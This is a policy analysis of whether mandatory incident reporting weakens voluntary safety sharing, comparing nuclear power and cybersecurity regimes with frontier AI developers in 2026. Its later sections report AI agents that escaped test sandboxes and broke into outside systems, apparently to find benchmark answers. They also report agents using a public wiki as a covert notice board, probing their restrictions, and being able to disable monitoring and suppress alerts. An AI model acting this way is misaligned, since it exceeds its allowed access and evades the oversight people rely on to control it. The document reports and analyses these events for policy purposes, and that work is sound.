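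Denmark's Patient Safety Act, in force since 2004, requires health professionals to report harmful events but bars the use of their reports to discipline them. The country's 2001 aviation law similarly protects pilots and controllers who report on time. The Patient Safety Act directly addresses a nurse's fear of losing her job, while the American privilege does so only indirectly, by keeping documents out of disciplinary proceedings. The Danish act does less for an organisation that mainly fears being sued. A similar rule for AI could protect an engineer from her employer while leaving the employer's own legal exposure unchanged.

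## Whether rival companies keep sharing once they must report: nuclear power and cybersecurity

Most of the evidence from aviation and medicine concerns individuals, but in nuclear power and cybersecurity, as in the AI clubs, companies do the sharing. A company has to consider lawsuits, insurers and sometimes competitors before it admits anything. Neither industry matches frontier AI exactly. American electric utilities mostly had regional monopolies when they began to share, so they generally could not take each other's customers. Banks do compete, but the security information they exchange is mostly about their attackers and includes little about their own failures.

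### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nuclear utilities responded by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to help one another run their plants more safely, according to the audit office of Congress (GAO, 1991).

The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the plants and can fine their owners. It also requires operators to file licensee event reports on specified failures and abnormal events, many of which harm nobody. INPO has no legal powers, but it sends its own teams to inspect plants, grades them confidentially, and alerts its members to safety problems.

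Mandatory reporting and confidential sharing have run side by side in nuclear power for more than four decades. This counts against the strongest version of the Frontier Model Forum's warning, because operators have kept sharing even though they must report events well short of serious harm. But operators already had to report events before INPO existed, so nobody can compare their sharing before and after the reporting duty began.

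#### Why the operators take part

Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), drew on well over a hundred interviews and credits INPO with a large part in the industry's improvement after the accident. The main reason, reflected in his title, was that another meltdown anywhere would have threatened every operator, so each had an interest in how the worst plant was run. He calls the result communitarian regulation and devotes a chapter to the industry's shared morality, which resembles the professional duty that Cohen thought compulsion would destroy in hospitals. In nuclear power, that sense of duty seems to have developed alongside a strict regulator.

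In a presentation, James Ellis, a former head of INPO, gave a more practical list of reasons the institute works. It included the personal involvement of chief executives, inspectors on loan from member companies, blunt language, numerical grades, pressure from the rest of the industry, and insurance rates. He also listed confidentiality, and independence from both the members and the regulator.

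Insurance probably matters more than it first appears. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must help to pay. Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the NRC, calls this a "suicide pact" and thinks it pushed the utilities into founding INPO. He also says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If he is right, membership is voluntary only in theory, and the threat of losing insurance gives INPO a sanction that the early Responsible Care programme lacked.

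INPO also sends experienced operators to spend days at a plant, where they may find an embarrassing detail that the manager left out of a message. The Forum's published terms mention no such visits.

#### The opposite risk

In 1991, Congress was worried that private sharing might be weakening public oversight, the reverse of crowding out. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) examined whether the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own and leaving INPO to warn operators of safety problems when the NRC should have issued public notices. A regulator has a reason to do less when it knows a competent industry group exists. A state office with few technical staff could similarly assume that AI developers had already warned one another about a flaw, although developers outside the group would not have been told.

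#### A rule that the NRC dropped

In February 1996, the NRC proposed making more of this information compulsory. Operators would have had to report on the reliability and availability of their most safety-critical equipment, such as how often a backup pump failed to start and how long it was out of service. They would also have had to keep the data at the plant for inspectors.

Through its trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry offered to supply the data voluntarily. According to an NRC staff paper, some of the data would come from EPIX, a new INPO database that replaced an older one, and the industry promised to work with the NRC on what the database should hold. In May 1997, the staff recommended accepting the offer.

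Commissioner Dicus, in *Notation Vote Response Sheet*, approved the plan on condition that the data's main user at the NRC advise the Commission after a year on whether the voluntary approach had succeeded. Commissioner Rogers, in *Notation Vote Response Sheet*, thought a voluntary system would make it easier to apply lessons learned along the way. That December, the NRC (1998) announced it was withdrawing the proposed rule.

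The threat of a rule therefore led companies to share, as economists who study self-regulation would predict, and it worked because the regulator was willing to hold off on imposing the rule. The lawmakers behind the three state AI acts have not offered developers a similar bargain.

The nuclear case also shows only that the industry would supply numbers to avoid a rule, not that it would be frank about its mistakes. The operators already had a database, and INPO was already giving the NRC some performance figures, so the threat of a rule expanded an existing exchange. Pump failure rates are much easier to hand over than an account of what managers overlooked.

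### American companies under attack

In 1998, the US government began encouraging each critical industry to set up an information sharing and analysis centre, a membership group that passes on warnings about cyberattacks. If a bank catches a fraudulent email campaign, it can send the centre the senders' addresses and a digital fingerprint of the malicious software, known as indicators, so that other banks can block both.

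Other countries have copied the idea. Australia's Health Cyber Security Network has 60 members that run more than 600 health facilities, and members report that its warnings help them fix weaknesses faster, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *2025 Review* (2026). The government was assessing its own strategy in that review, so it had some reason to be generous.

A cybersecurity indicator reveals little about the company that shares it. A bank that shares one from a malicious email does not have to say whether any employee opened the email, or how long the attacker was inside its network. This makes sharing among rivals much easier, but it also makes frequent sharing of indicators weak evidence that companies will admit their own failures to one another.

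#### A protective law that keeps expiring

Congress gave this exchange legal protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies share threat information with the government and each other (Congressional Research Service, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, 2026). Its main protections are an exemption from public-records requests, limits on liability for sharing, and an assurance that sharing does not waive a company's legal privileges (Inside Privacy, 2026). It also restricts how regulators may use what companies share, according to the law firm Hunton (2026). Of these protections, the state AI laws offer only the public-records exemption, and only for reports required by or submitted under those laws.

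The protections were due to last ten years and expired on 30 September 2025, just before a federal government shutdown began. Congress did not restore them until 12 November, and then only to the end of January 2026. On 3 February 2026, President Trump signed a renewal to the end of September, which was retroactive to the original expiry date, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). Congress has since extended them again, to 11 December 2026. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the law through 2035, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026).

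The law lapsed for six weeks in the autumn of 2025, which makes the lapse a small test of whether companies share less when their legal exposure rises. Computer Weekly (2026) judged that the effect on sharing appeared limited. When Congress restored the law, Cybersecurity Dive thought that companies that had stopped sharing might be unwilling to start again because the law was due to expire again soon. Neither publication gave a count of what companies shared.

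Even a count might have been hard to interpret, because the lapse lasted only six weeks and companies may have expected Congress to renew the law and cover the gap, as it eventually did. A long lapse with no sign of renewal would be a better test. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) warns that the run of short renewals already makes it hard for companies to know whether they can rely on the law. Members of an AI club that depended on a temporary privilege would have the same difficulty, and their lawyers would presumably advise them to write as though the privilege might disappear.

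#### A reporting duty that has not started

In 2022, Congress also passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Until then, the government had mostly relied on companies to report attacks voluntarily. According to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), two large attacks changed lawmakers' minds. One was on SolarWinds, whose software many government agencies used, and the other shut down the Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel supply line.

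Companies will have to report a substantial incident to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA has estimated that about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors would have to comply, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

The duty does not apply yet because CISA must first write a detailed rule. It published a proposal in April 2024, and companies complained that it was burdensome, defined terms unclearly and overlapped with other reporting requirements. CISA missed its target of September 2026 and sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported that the rule was still under review on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears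 Completion* (2026) predicts that it will take effect in early 2027 and exempt companies that already report to another federal agency that has a sharing agreement with CISA. Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reports that, for now, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA and everyone else does so by choice.

American cybersecurity therefore offers no evidence yet of how CIRCIA's reporting duty affects voluntary sharing, but it could soon. A proper study would count what the same companies sent to their sector's centre in the year before the rule and the year after, and compare the change with that at companies the rule doesn't cover. The centres hold those records, and a sector may have hundreds of members, so a researcher could publish totals without exposing any one company. The Forum has too few members for its totals to give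 the same protection.

### Australia's guarded companies

Australian officials say they have seen voluntary reporting decline under a compulsory system. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), an intelligence agency that gives free technical help to organisations under cyberattack, depends on them to call early and explain what they are seeing. Since 2022, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious cyber incidents to the government.

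In 2024, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) told parliament that private companies were sending it fewer and less detailed reports, with the clearest fall among critical infrastructure operators. It had lost early warnings of new weaknesses and the technical information it uses to see national patterns. According to iTnews' *ASD sees "frequency, richness" of cyber info sharing fall away*, the agency attributed this partly to growing regulation, which had led companies to take "a more compliance-based approach" and check each report against the rules.

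Hamish Hansford, a senior official responsible for cyber and infrastructure security, also said that companies "are reporting [only] what they have to report", according to iTnews' *LockBit lessons drive Australia to stand up early IR sharing mechanism*. Stephanie Crowe of ASD told a parliamentary inquiry that companies were coming forward voluntarily less often. InnovationAus' *Falloff in cyber reports as businesses lawyer up* linked the decline to companies' growing reliance on lawyers.

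This strongly supports the view that duties reduce candour. The reporters are companies, the decline was sharpest among those with the heaviest duties, and the officials blamed regulation even though their own government had chosen to regulate. They also described two mechanisms that the Forum's supporters would predict, with companies checking what the rules required and consulting lawyers before speaking.

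But it is testimony, without published counts. ASD was asking parliament for a new legal protection at the time, and a decline in reporting was its best argument. ASD attributed the decline only partly to regulation. Australia had also suffered several very large data breaches since 2022, followed by lawsuits and investigations, so companies would have had reason to be careful even without a reporting duty. The agency described what companies told the government, and their willingness to talk to one another may have changed less, or not at all.

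#### The limited-use rule

Parliament responded in November 2024 by creating a limited-use obligation. The government cannot use the information it covers for regulatory purposes or as evidence against the organisation that supplied it, according to IDM's *Enterprise Cyber Incident Costs Surge 219% in 2025 says ACSC*. One Act covers information that organisations give voluntarily to ASD, and another covers what they give to the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who manages the government's response to major incidents.

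Two features of this protection would interest AI developers. According to the Department of Home Affairs' *Limited Use for the National Cyber Security Coordinator*, it still applies if the event turns out not to be a significant incident, or not a cyber incident at all. A company can therefore call before classifying the event, which removes much of the pressure that a legal threshold creates. HWL Ebsworth's *Australia's Cyber Security Bill 2024* explains that Parliament also extended the protection to one kind of compulsory report, the ransom payment reports that larger businesses have had to file since May 2025. European aviation rules also protect both required and voluntary reports.

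The Australian Signals Directorate (2024) tells lawyers that the rule is not a safe harbour from legal liability. The rule protects what a company shares, but regulators and the police can still use their own powers to demand the same facts from the company. It does not protect anyone who gives false information, and it has exceptions for royal commissions and coroners' inquiries.

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the privacy regulator, still objected that the rule could hamper future enforcement action and so weaken deterrence, according to iTnews' *OAIC braces for impact of cyber info sharing*. In the Parliament of Australia's *Evidence to the Committee*, company witnesses supported the aims of the legislation but worried about having to report the same event more than once.

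#### Has it worked?

ASD responded to more than 1,200 incidents in the financial year to June 2025, 11% more than the year before, and calls to its hotline rose by 16%, according to the law firm Sparke Helmore. These figures are consistent with companies becoming more willing to talk. But the rule was in force for only about the last seven months of that year, and attacks may have become more common. ASD also warned organisations of possible attacks more than 1,700 times, up 83%, and some of those warnings may have led to its incident responses.

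The Australian Defence Ministers' *Annual Cyber Threat Report highlights persistent threat to individuals* (2025) attributes the increase in reporting to greater awareness of cybersecurity and does not mention the new rule. Ministers would have had good reason to call the rule a success if they had evidence. According to its review, the government sent nearly 3 million indicators to 450 partner organisations, but we can infer little from that about what companies volunteer.

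Australia has required most federal bodies to join a cybersecurity partnership programme run by the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) since July 2024, but this has not ensured that they report incidents. iTnews' *Government entities not reporting cyber incidents to ASD* says that 99% had joined a year later. Yet only 35% of federal bodies reported at least half of the incidents they had seen, up from 32% the year before, according to Cyber Daily's *Government agencies simply aren't reporting cyber incidents to the ASD* (2026). The figure includes minor incidents that they may not have had to report. Competition cannot explain the low reporting, because these bodies have no rivals or shareholders.

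### Britain's promise between agencies

British companies had a similar fear. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, helps victims of cyberattacks, while the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law and can fine those victims for poor security. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *ICO and NCSC sign joint MOU*, its clients sometimes asked whether telling the NCSC would mean telling the ICO.

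In September 2023, the heads of the NCSC and the ICO signed an agreement that the NCSC will never pass on what an organisation tells it in confidence unless the organisation consents. The NCSC will remind companies to consider their legal duties, but it will not give a view on whether they must report an incident, according to Lewis Silkin (2023). The ICO shares information more freely with the NCSC, giving it anonymised totals, but it gives details of particular incidents only if they are of national significance, as Edgar reports.

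The agencies also dealt with the problem of overworked staff. In the first hours after an attack, the ICO is meant to let a company concentrate on working with the NCSC and the people repairing its systems.

The ICO also promised to explore how it could show openly that meaningful engagement with the NCSC would lower a company's fine, according to The Record. This gives companies a reason to come forward, whereas the Australian rule only removes a risk. The agreement is not legally binding, however, as Inside Privacy points out, so companies have to trust the agencies to keep their word after their leaders change.

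Lewis Silkin welcomed the agreement but wrote that its effectiveness remained to be seen. According to Slaughter and May, the ICO signed a nearly identical one in September 2024 with the National Crime Agency, which investigates serious crime. Officials evidently thought the idea worth repeating, but this doesn't show that companies have become more candid.

### What carries over to AI developers

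AI developers most resemble nuclear operators in being few. Hundreds of thousands of organisations will come under the American cybersecurity rule, and nobody will notice if one of them says less than before. The heads of the frontier developers could meet in one room, as the utilities' chief executives do to discuss INPO's findings. Peer pressure can work in a group that small, but INPO's members also know something about one another's performance from inspections, while the members of an AI club know only what the others choose to tell them.

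INPO's visits would be hard for AI developers to copy, since some of its inspectors are on loan from other utilities. An engineer lent by one AI developer to inspect another would see training methods that are very valuable to her employer. The club could instead use permanent staff or outside experts, and ask them to check only whether the member had shared the incidents in its own log.

Rivalry should affect the sharing of some kinds of information more than others. A jailbreak that a customer tried resembles a cybersecurity threat indicator, because it describes an attacker's method. Cybersecurity gives some reason to expect rivals to keep sharing such information under a reporting duty, provided they can leave out how long they took to notice the attempt. A finding that a developer's own model has deceived its monitors is closer to admitting a fault in the product. Indicator exchanges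 offer little guidance on whether rivals would share such findings. Nuclear operators did admit faults to one another, but they were not competing for customers.

Shared financial loss is the hardest feature of the nuclear system to reproduce. A disaster at one AI developer might bring stricter rules on the others, but no law would make them pay for it. Legislators could change that by requiring developers to insure one another against catastrophic harm, as reactor owners do. Each developer would then have a financial reason to care whether its rivals had closed a dangerous gap, and insurers could cover only members of a safety-sharing group. Careful developers might also have to pay for a failure they could not have prevented, which is presumably why the utilities wanted inspectors as well as insurance.

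Australia's experience suggests that a legislature extending the AI reporting duties should watch for companies volunteering information more slowly and in less detail. This was the first sign of trouble in Australia, and it appeared within about two years of the duty. A limited-use rule like Australia's, which restricts how the government uses what companies tell it, might prevent this for reports to a state office. It would not help with messages between developers unless legislators wrote it to cover them too.

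## What frontier AI developers have reported and shared so far

Australian officials had read companies' reports for years, so they could tell that the companies had become more guarded. Nobody outside the AI industry has a similar record of messages between developers to compare. The public record for 2026 is mostly a list of incidents, which came to light with the help of victims, outside researchers, a state investigation and developers' own decisions to disclose.

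| When it came out | What came out | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Frontier Model Forum members had exchanged jailbreaks and other findings | The club, whose staff chose to publish a general account |
| 16 July | An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face | The victim |
| 20 July | An OpenAI model had escaped a test environment and posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code | OpenAI's choice |
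| 21 July | OpenAI's models had carried out the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI's choice, after the victim had spoken |
| 30 July | Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations | Anthropic's choice, after it reviewed old tests |
| Some weeks later | A Meta model had exploited a flaw in another company's service | Meta's choice |
| Early September | OpenAI's agents had used a German website as a message board | Outside researchers |
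| 11 September | OpenAI's agents had used RubyGems, a software registry, to get online | Outside researchers |
| Early October | OpenAI's internal agents could switch off its monitoring | OpenAI's choice |
| 16 November | OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing | A state investigation |

No state reporting requirement appears to have prompted any of these disclosures. European law may have helped prompt one, because OpenAI also reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office.

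### The Forum's first year

About a year after its members signed the sharing agreement, the Frontier Model Forum announced that they had exchanged information in all three of the agreement's categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Members had also used the agreement to write guidance on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and to build datasets for testing how models respond to them.

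Jailbreak collections, like a bank's threat indicators, describe attackers' methods and are among the easier things to share with a rival. Sharing accounts of alarming new capabilities would be a better test of candour. The only evidence that members have done this is the Forum's general statement, which described no case in which one member's warning changed another's model.

Most of that first year also fell before California's law took effect in January 2026, so the Forum's account describes how members shared when almost no American reporting duty applied to them. It would be most useful as a baseline, but the Forum would first have to publish a comparable account for 2027.

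### How the Hugging Face breach came out

Developers had some warning that models might escape from their test environments. In April, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model got out of an isolated system after a researcher challenged it to escape and send a message. It then reached the wider internet, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

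In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, using a benchmark called ExploitGym and turning off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks. It confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software packages. The models found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, apparently because it might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face's investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the models between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The investigators found that the only customer content the models had opened was five datasets that seemed related to hacking benchmarks.

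Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it to its own test. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July and said it was sharing preliminary findings to help defenders, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. OpenAI's choice to disclose was not entirely free, because Hugging Face had a detailed record of the attack and might have traced it to OpenAI anyway. The 20 July disclosure about the model that posted on GitHub is probably better evidence of candour, because no victim had announced that escape first.

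OpenAI's disclosure drew mixed reactions. Hugging Face's chief executive said he was grateful for the collaboration, while David Krueger, founder of the advocacy group Evitable, wrote, "Let's not celebrate them for telling us about it." A developer deciding whether to disclose a similar escape would have noticed both.

### Why the state duty arguably did not apply

KQED reported in July that California's law did not require OpenAI to report the breach. Arnold and Llerena reached a more tentative view by applying the law's definition of a critical safety incident one element at a time. Three of the definition's four categories require injury or catastrophic harm, which the breach did not cause. The remaining category, deception by the model, has three elements.

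| Element | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring | The models bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen information | They may simply have used every available means, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had hidden anything |
| This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | The test was meant to draw out hacking skill, not an attack on a real company | It was still an evaluation, and OpenAI had removed the usual filters |
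| It demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents that can hack without human direction could do more damage | Most improvements in a model's abilities raise its potential for harm, and this breach caused little financial loss and no injury |

Arnold and Llerena think the third element is the hardest to satisfy. They treat the second as arguably met, whereas KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute's wording favours Arnold and Llerena, because it excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself. But careful readers of the same clause reached opposite conclusions, and a company's lawyers would have good reason to choose the one that avoids a report.

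OpenAI's October disclosure comes closer to the definition. The company reported that its internally deployed agents could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If an agent did this during ordinary work, the first two elements would probably be met, and only the increase in catastrophic risk would be arguable. If OpenAI found the ability in a test designed to look for it, the exclusion would apply. The public cannot tell whether OpenAI filed a report, because California keeps such reports confidential.

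### What rivals found when they looked

The Hugging Face breach apparently prompted Anthropic to search its own records. The company reviewed more than 140,000 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached other organisations' live systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. The models were supposed to be in secure test environments, but a configuration error gave them internet access. They got in through weak passwords and systems that required no password, without needing any newly discovered flaw.

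Meta's case was similar. SHOOTonline reported that a "misconfiguration" during tests by Irregular, a company Meta had hired, gave a Meta model internet access, and the model exploited a flaw in another company's service. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* mentions reports of similar cases at the Chinese developer Moonshot.

This sequence is good evidence that one company's public admission can prompt others. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not mean they had had none. Meta soon showed that this caution was justified. No American law required the reviews. A duty that begins when a company discovers an incident would not have required them either, because Anthropic found its three cases only when it went back through its logs.

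The sequence of events is less encouraging about the Forum. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all helped to pilot its information exchange, and all three ran tests that let a model onto the internet. They may not have warned each other about faulty test environments before July, or they may have done so and nobody acted on it. The agreement may also have a gap, because its categories cover flaws in models, attacks on models and dangerous capabilities, and a badly configured test environment at a contractor does not fit neatly into any of them. A model breaking out of a sound environment would fit much more easily, as a capability of concern.

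### What outsiders found first

Two other incidents involving OpenAI's agents happened before the Hugging Face breach but became public later. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, as a shared notice board. They stored results, exchanged links and answers, and left hints for later agents. Some also tested ways to get around their restrictions. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026).

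RubyGems, a registry of software written in the Ruby programming language, stopped accepting new registrations for four days from 12 May. It also deleted over 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times. On 11 September, independent researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the site, but told AFP they did so only to get online for harmless tasks. It said it could not confirm the attempts to exploit flaws, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

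The researchers' findings came two months after the agents stopped using the German site and four months after the trouble at RubyGems. If OpenAI already knew, it left two relevant incidents out of its voluntary disclosures in July. If it did not know, the problem was poor monitoring, and a company cannot disclose what it has not noticed, whether reporting is mandatory or voluntary. The second explanation is quite plausible, since KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important.

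On 16 September, five days after the RubyGems findings, OpenAI described further cases in which its models had acted unexpectedly. It also announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. Supporters of voluntary disclosure can cite this as a company improving its own practice, though it came after outsiders had exposed the gaps and while legislators in several places were discussing stricter rules.

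### Reports to the European AI Office

OpenAI and Anthropic each briefed the European Commission privately on the July incidents before the public learned of them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI later reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office under the AI Act. That report appears to be the only formal incident report by a frontier developer that any authority has confirmed. No report to California's Office of Emergency Services has become public.

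It is less clear whether OpenAI filed anything else. On 7 September, ABC Color quoted Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, who was asked about the German site and confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report. He would not say when the Commission received it. Eleven days later, Euractiv found that OpenAI had not reported the German incident or filed a formal report about RubyGems. Regnier probably meant the Hugging Face report.

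Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty as covering only its most serious incident. Australian officials described something similar, with companies reporting only what they must. But the AI Act does not make clear how serious an incident has to be, and OpenAI might have thought that agents leaving notes on a website was not serious enough.

The Act might not have required the Hugging Face report either. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Other lawyers doubt that the Act covered the breach at all, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A Commission representative took the view that the Act can apply when a model breaks out of its test and affects the European market.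 If the doubters are right, the existence of a reporting duty led OpenAI to file a report that the duty did not require.

The early briefings did not satisfy the AI Office. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relied on reporting by Euronews, reports that the office sent both companies requests for information on security, outside evaluations and monitoring because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. These requests came to light in October, but the Commission had already confirmed on 1 September that it had sent formal requests to more than 30 AI providers, evidently including some that had said nothing. This weakens the argument, which people who fear crowding out might make, that a private briefing now invites an official inquiry.

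Supporters of separate channels see the European arrangement as a warning about design. The office that receives early, informal accounts of incidents can also fine the company, a power that took effect in August. A developer that wanted to talk frankly about an uncertain incident would have no one else in the Commission to tell.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued the company on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its work and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The suit relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single out his company over a challenge that every major lab had identified. No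 court has ruled on the allegations.

California says in its complaint that OpenAI told state investigators it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported 27 of these incidents. IBTimes UK points out that these were not 80 successful attacks. If the state's figures are right, OpenAI had publicly reported at most a third of the cases it had counted.

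OpenAI had disclosed more about its failures than most of its rivals, yet a state official with legal powers learned of about three times as many as the company had made public. Supporters of a reporting duty could cite this as a strong example, but the two numbers may not measure the same thing. OpenAI could have left out trivial cases, grouped several into one public report, or still been reviewing the rest. The subpoena also may not have produced the larger figure, since IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the cases as ones the company itself reported.

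The lawsuit is also the clearest sign so far that candor can put a developer at legal risk. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own published reports, including the October disclosure about agents that could disable monitoring. It mainly alleges that OpenAI lacked the necessary safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI had come close to conceding this in its account of the Hugging Face attack, which it called a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In July, Arnold and Llerena had predicted that companies that volunteer information would attract more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. Four months later, the developer that had published most about its failures was the one in court, though it also had the most serious known incident.

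However, Bonta sued under laws that long predate SB 53 and could have used the same published reports if California had never passed it, so the exposure did not come from a reporting duty. Neither a use limit on incident reports nor a privilege for club messages would have kept out material that OpenAI had posted on its own website. The suit therefore gives developers a reason to publish less, but not obviously to tell one another less. Their private messages would be at risk only if the state or another plaintiff demanded them.

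California is seeking modest penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two named defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum fine for a single missing report under SB 53. Courts may count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits and change how it works, which could cost it far more.

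California also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively. If the accusation about employees is true, it is a problem for all three views of reporting, because mandatory reporting and voluntary sharing both depend on engineers who are willing to write down what went wrong.

### What California's law has produced

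SB 53's reporting duty has applied for almost a year without adding anything visible to the public record of incidents. That was partly by design, because the state's first yearly summary is not due until 2027 (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety*, 2025). That summary may contain few incidents or none. If it contains none, it could be that nothing met the definition, that companies read the definition narrowly, or that somebody failed to file.

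The Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, which Ziosi co-wrote, judges the law differently, by how it addresses an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench bad policies and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law is meant to ease this dilemma by making developers publish evidence about risks while public bodies check their claims. The report calls this approach "trust but verify" and predicts that the first decisions, such as how to sort information about incidents, will shape California's oversight for years.

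SB 53's incident reporting has not yet publicly met that standard. The evidence that changed legislators' minds in 2026 came from a victim, several independent researchers, voluntary disclosures and an investigation under other laws. The law may have done better with its other requirements, such as having developers publish safety frameworks and send the state summaries of their internal risk assessments. The Carnegie writers are well informed but close to the people they write about. One has since joined California's emergency office and another Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has gone to OpenAI.

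The rise in voluntary disclosures after the law took effect does not rule out that mandatory reporting discouraged voluntary sharing. Developers announced far more failures in the second half of 2026 than in all of 2025, but models that could break out of test environments arrived in the same period, so developers had more failures to announce. If a company had 5 incidents in one year and published all of them, then had 80 the next year and published 27, its disclosures would have risen more than fivefold while the share it disclosed fell to about a third. Calculating that share requires the total number of incidents, which is known only for OpenAI, and only for one unspecified period.

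The Forum's agreement, California's law, and the European duty and its fines all began between March 2025 and August 2026. If developers became more or less candid during 2026, the cause could be any of these, the Hugging Face breach, or fear of the legislation that might follow. Outsiders also cannot see what Forum members tell one another, which they would need to know to judge whether mandatory reporting weakens voluntary sharing. OpenAI may have warned the other members about its agents before it told the public on 21 July, or it may have told them nothing, and everything it has published is consistent with either.

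### Proposals to widen the duty

The incidents have made a broader reporting duty more likely. On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to California's AI laws, including how to make developers report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order named the Hugging Face attack as an example, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). OpenAI, the largest source of voluntary disclosures, had asked California to strengthen SB 53, at least on monitoring.

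The expert panel Newsom convened published its recommendations on 18 November. It wants developers to report more kinds of incident, and critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. It also wants to extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and suggests that state officials might assign auditors to developers. Auditors now depend on the companies they examine, and Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that they feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs.

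A duty of this kind would overlap with the club much more than the present one does. If OpenAI's 80 losses of control had all been reportable and had happened over one year, it would have owed the state a report every four or five days on average. Other developers could also have learned from each escape immediately. A regulator could then compare the date of every message about an escape with a 48-hour deadline, which is the situation the Forum's staff have warned about. OpenAI's announcement came five days after Hugging Face's, which suggests that the deadline could be hard to meet, although much depends on whether the 48 hours start when an incident happens or when the developer realises that its own model was responsible.

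Congress may also act. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, to expand the reporting of safety incidents and override only state AI laws that are less strict, according to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed a caucus that plans to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction, using members' contacts in industry and government to find the causes. The caucus would be another body asking developers for a candid account in the first days after an incident, and it has no evident power to keep that account out of court.

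Starting 7 December, California's legislators can introduce bills based on the panel's recommendations. None of the measures CalMatters lists would protect the messages developers send one another.
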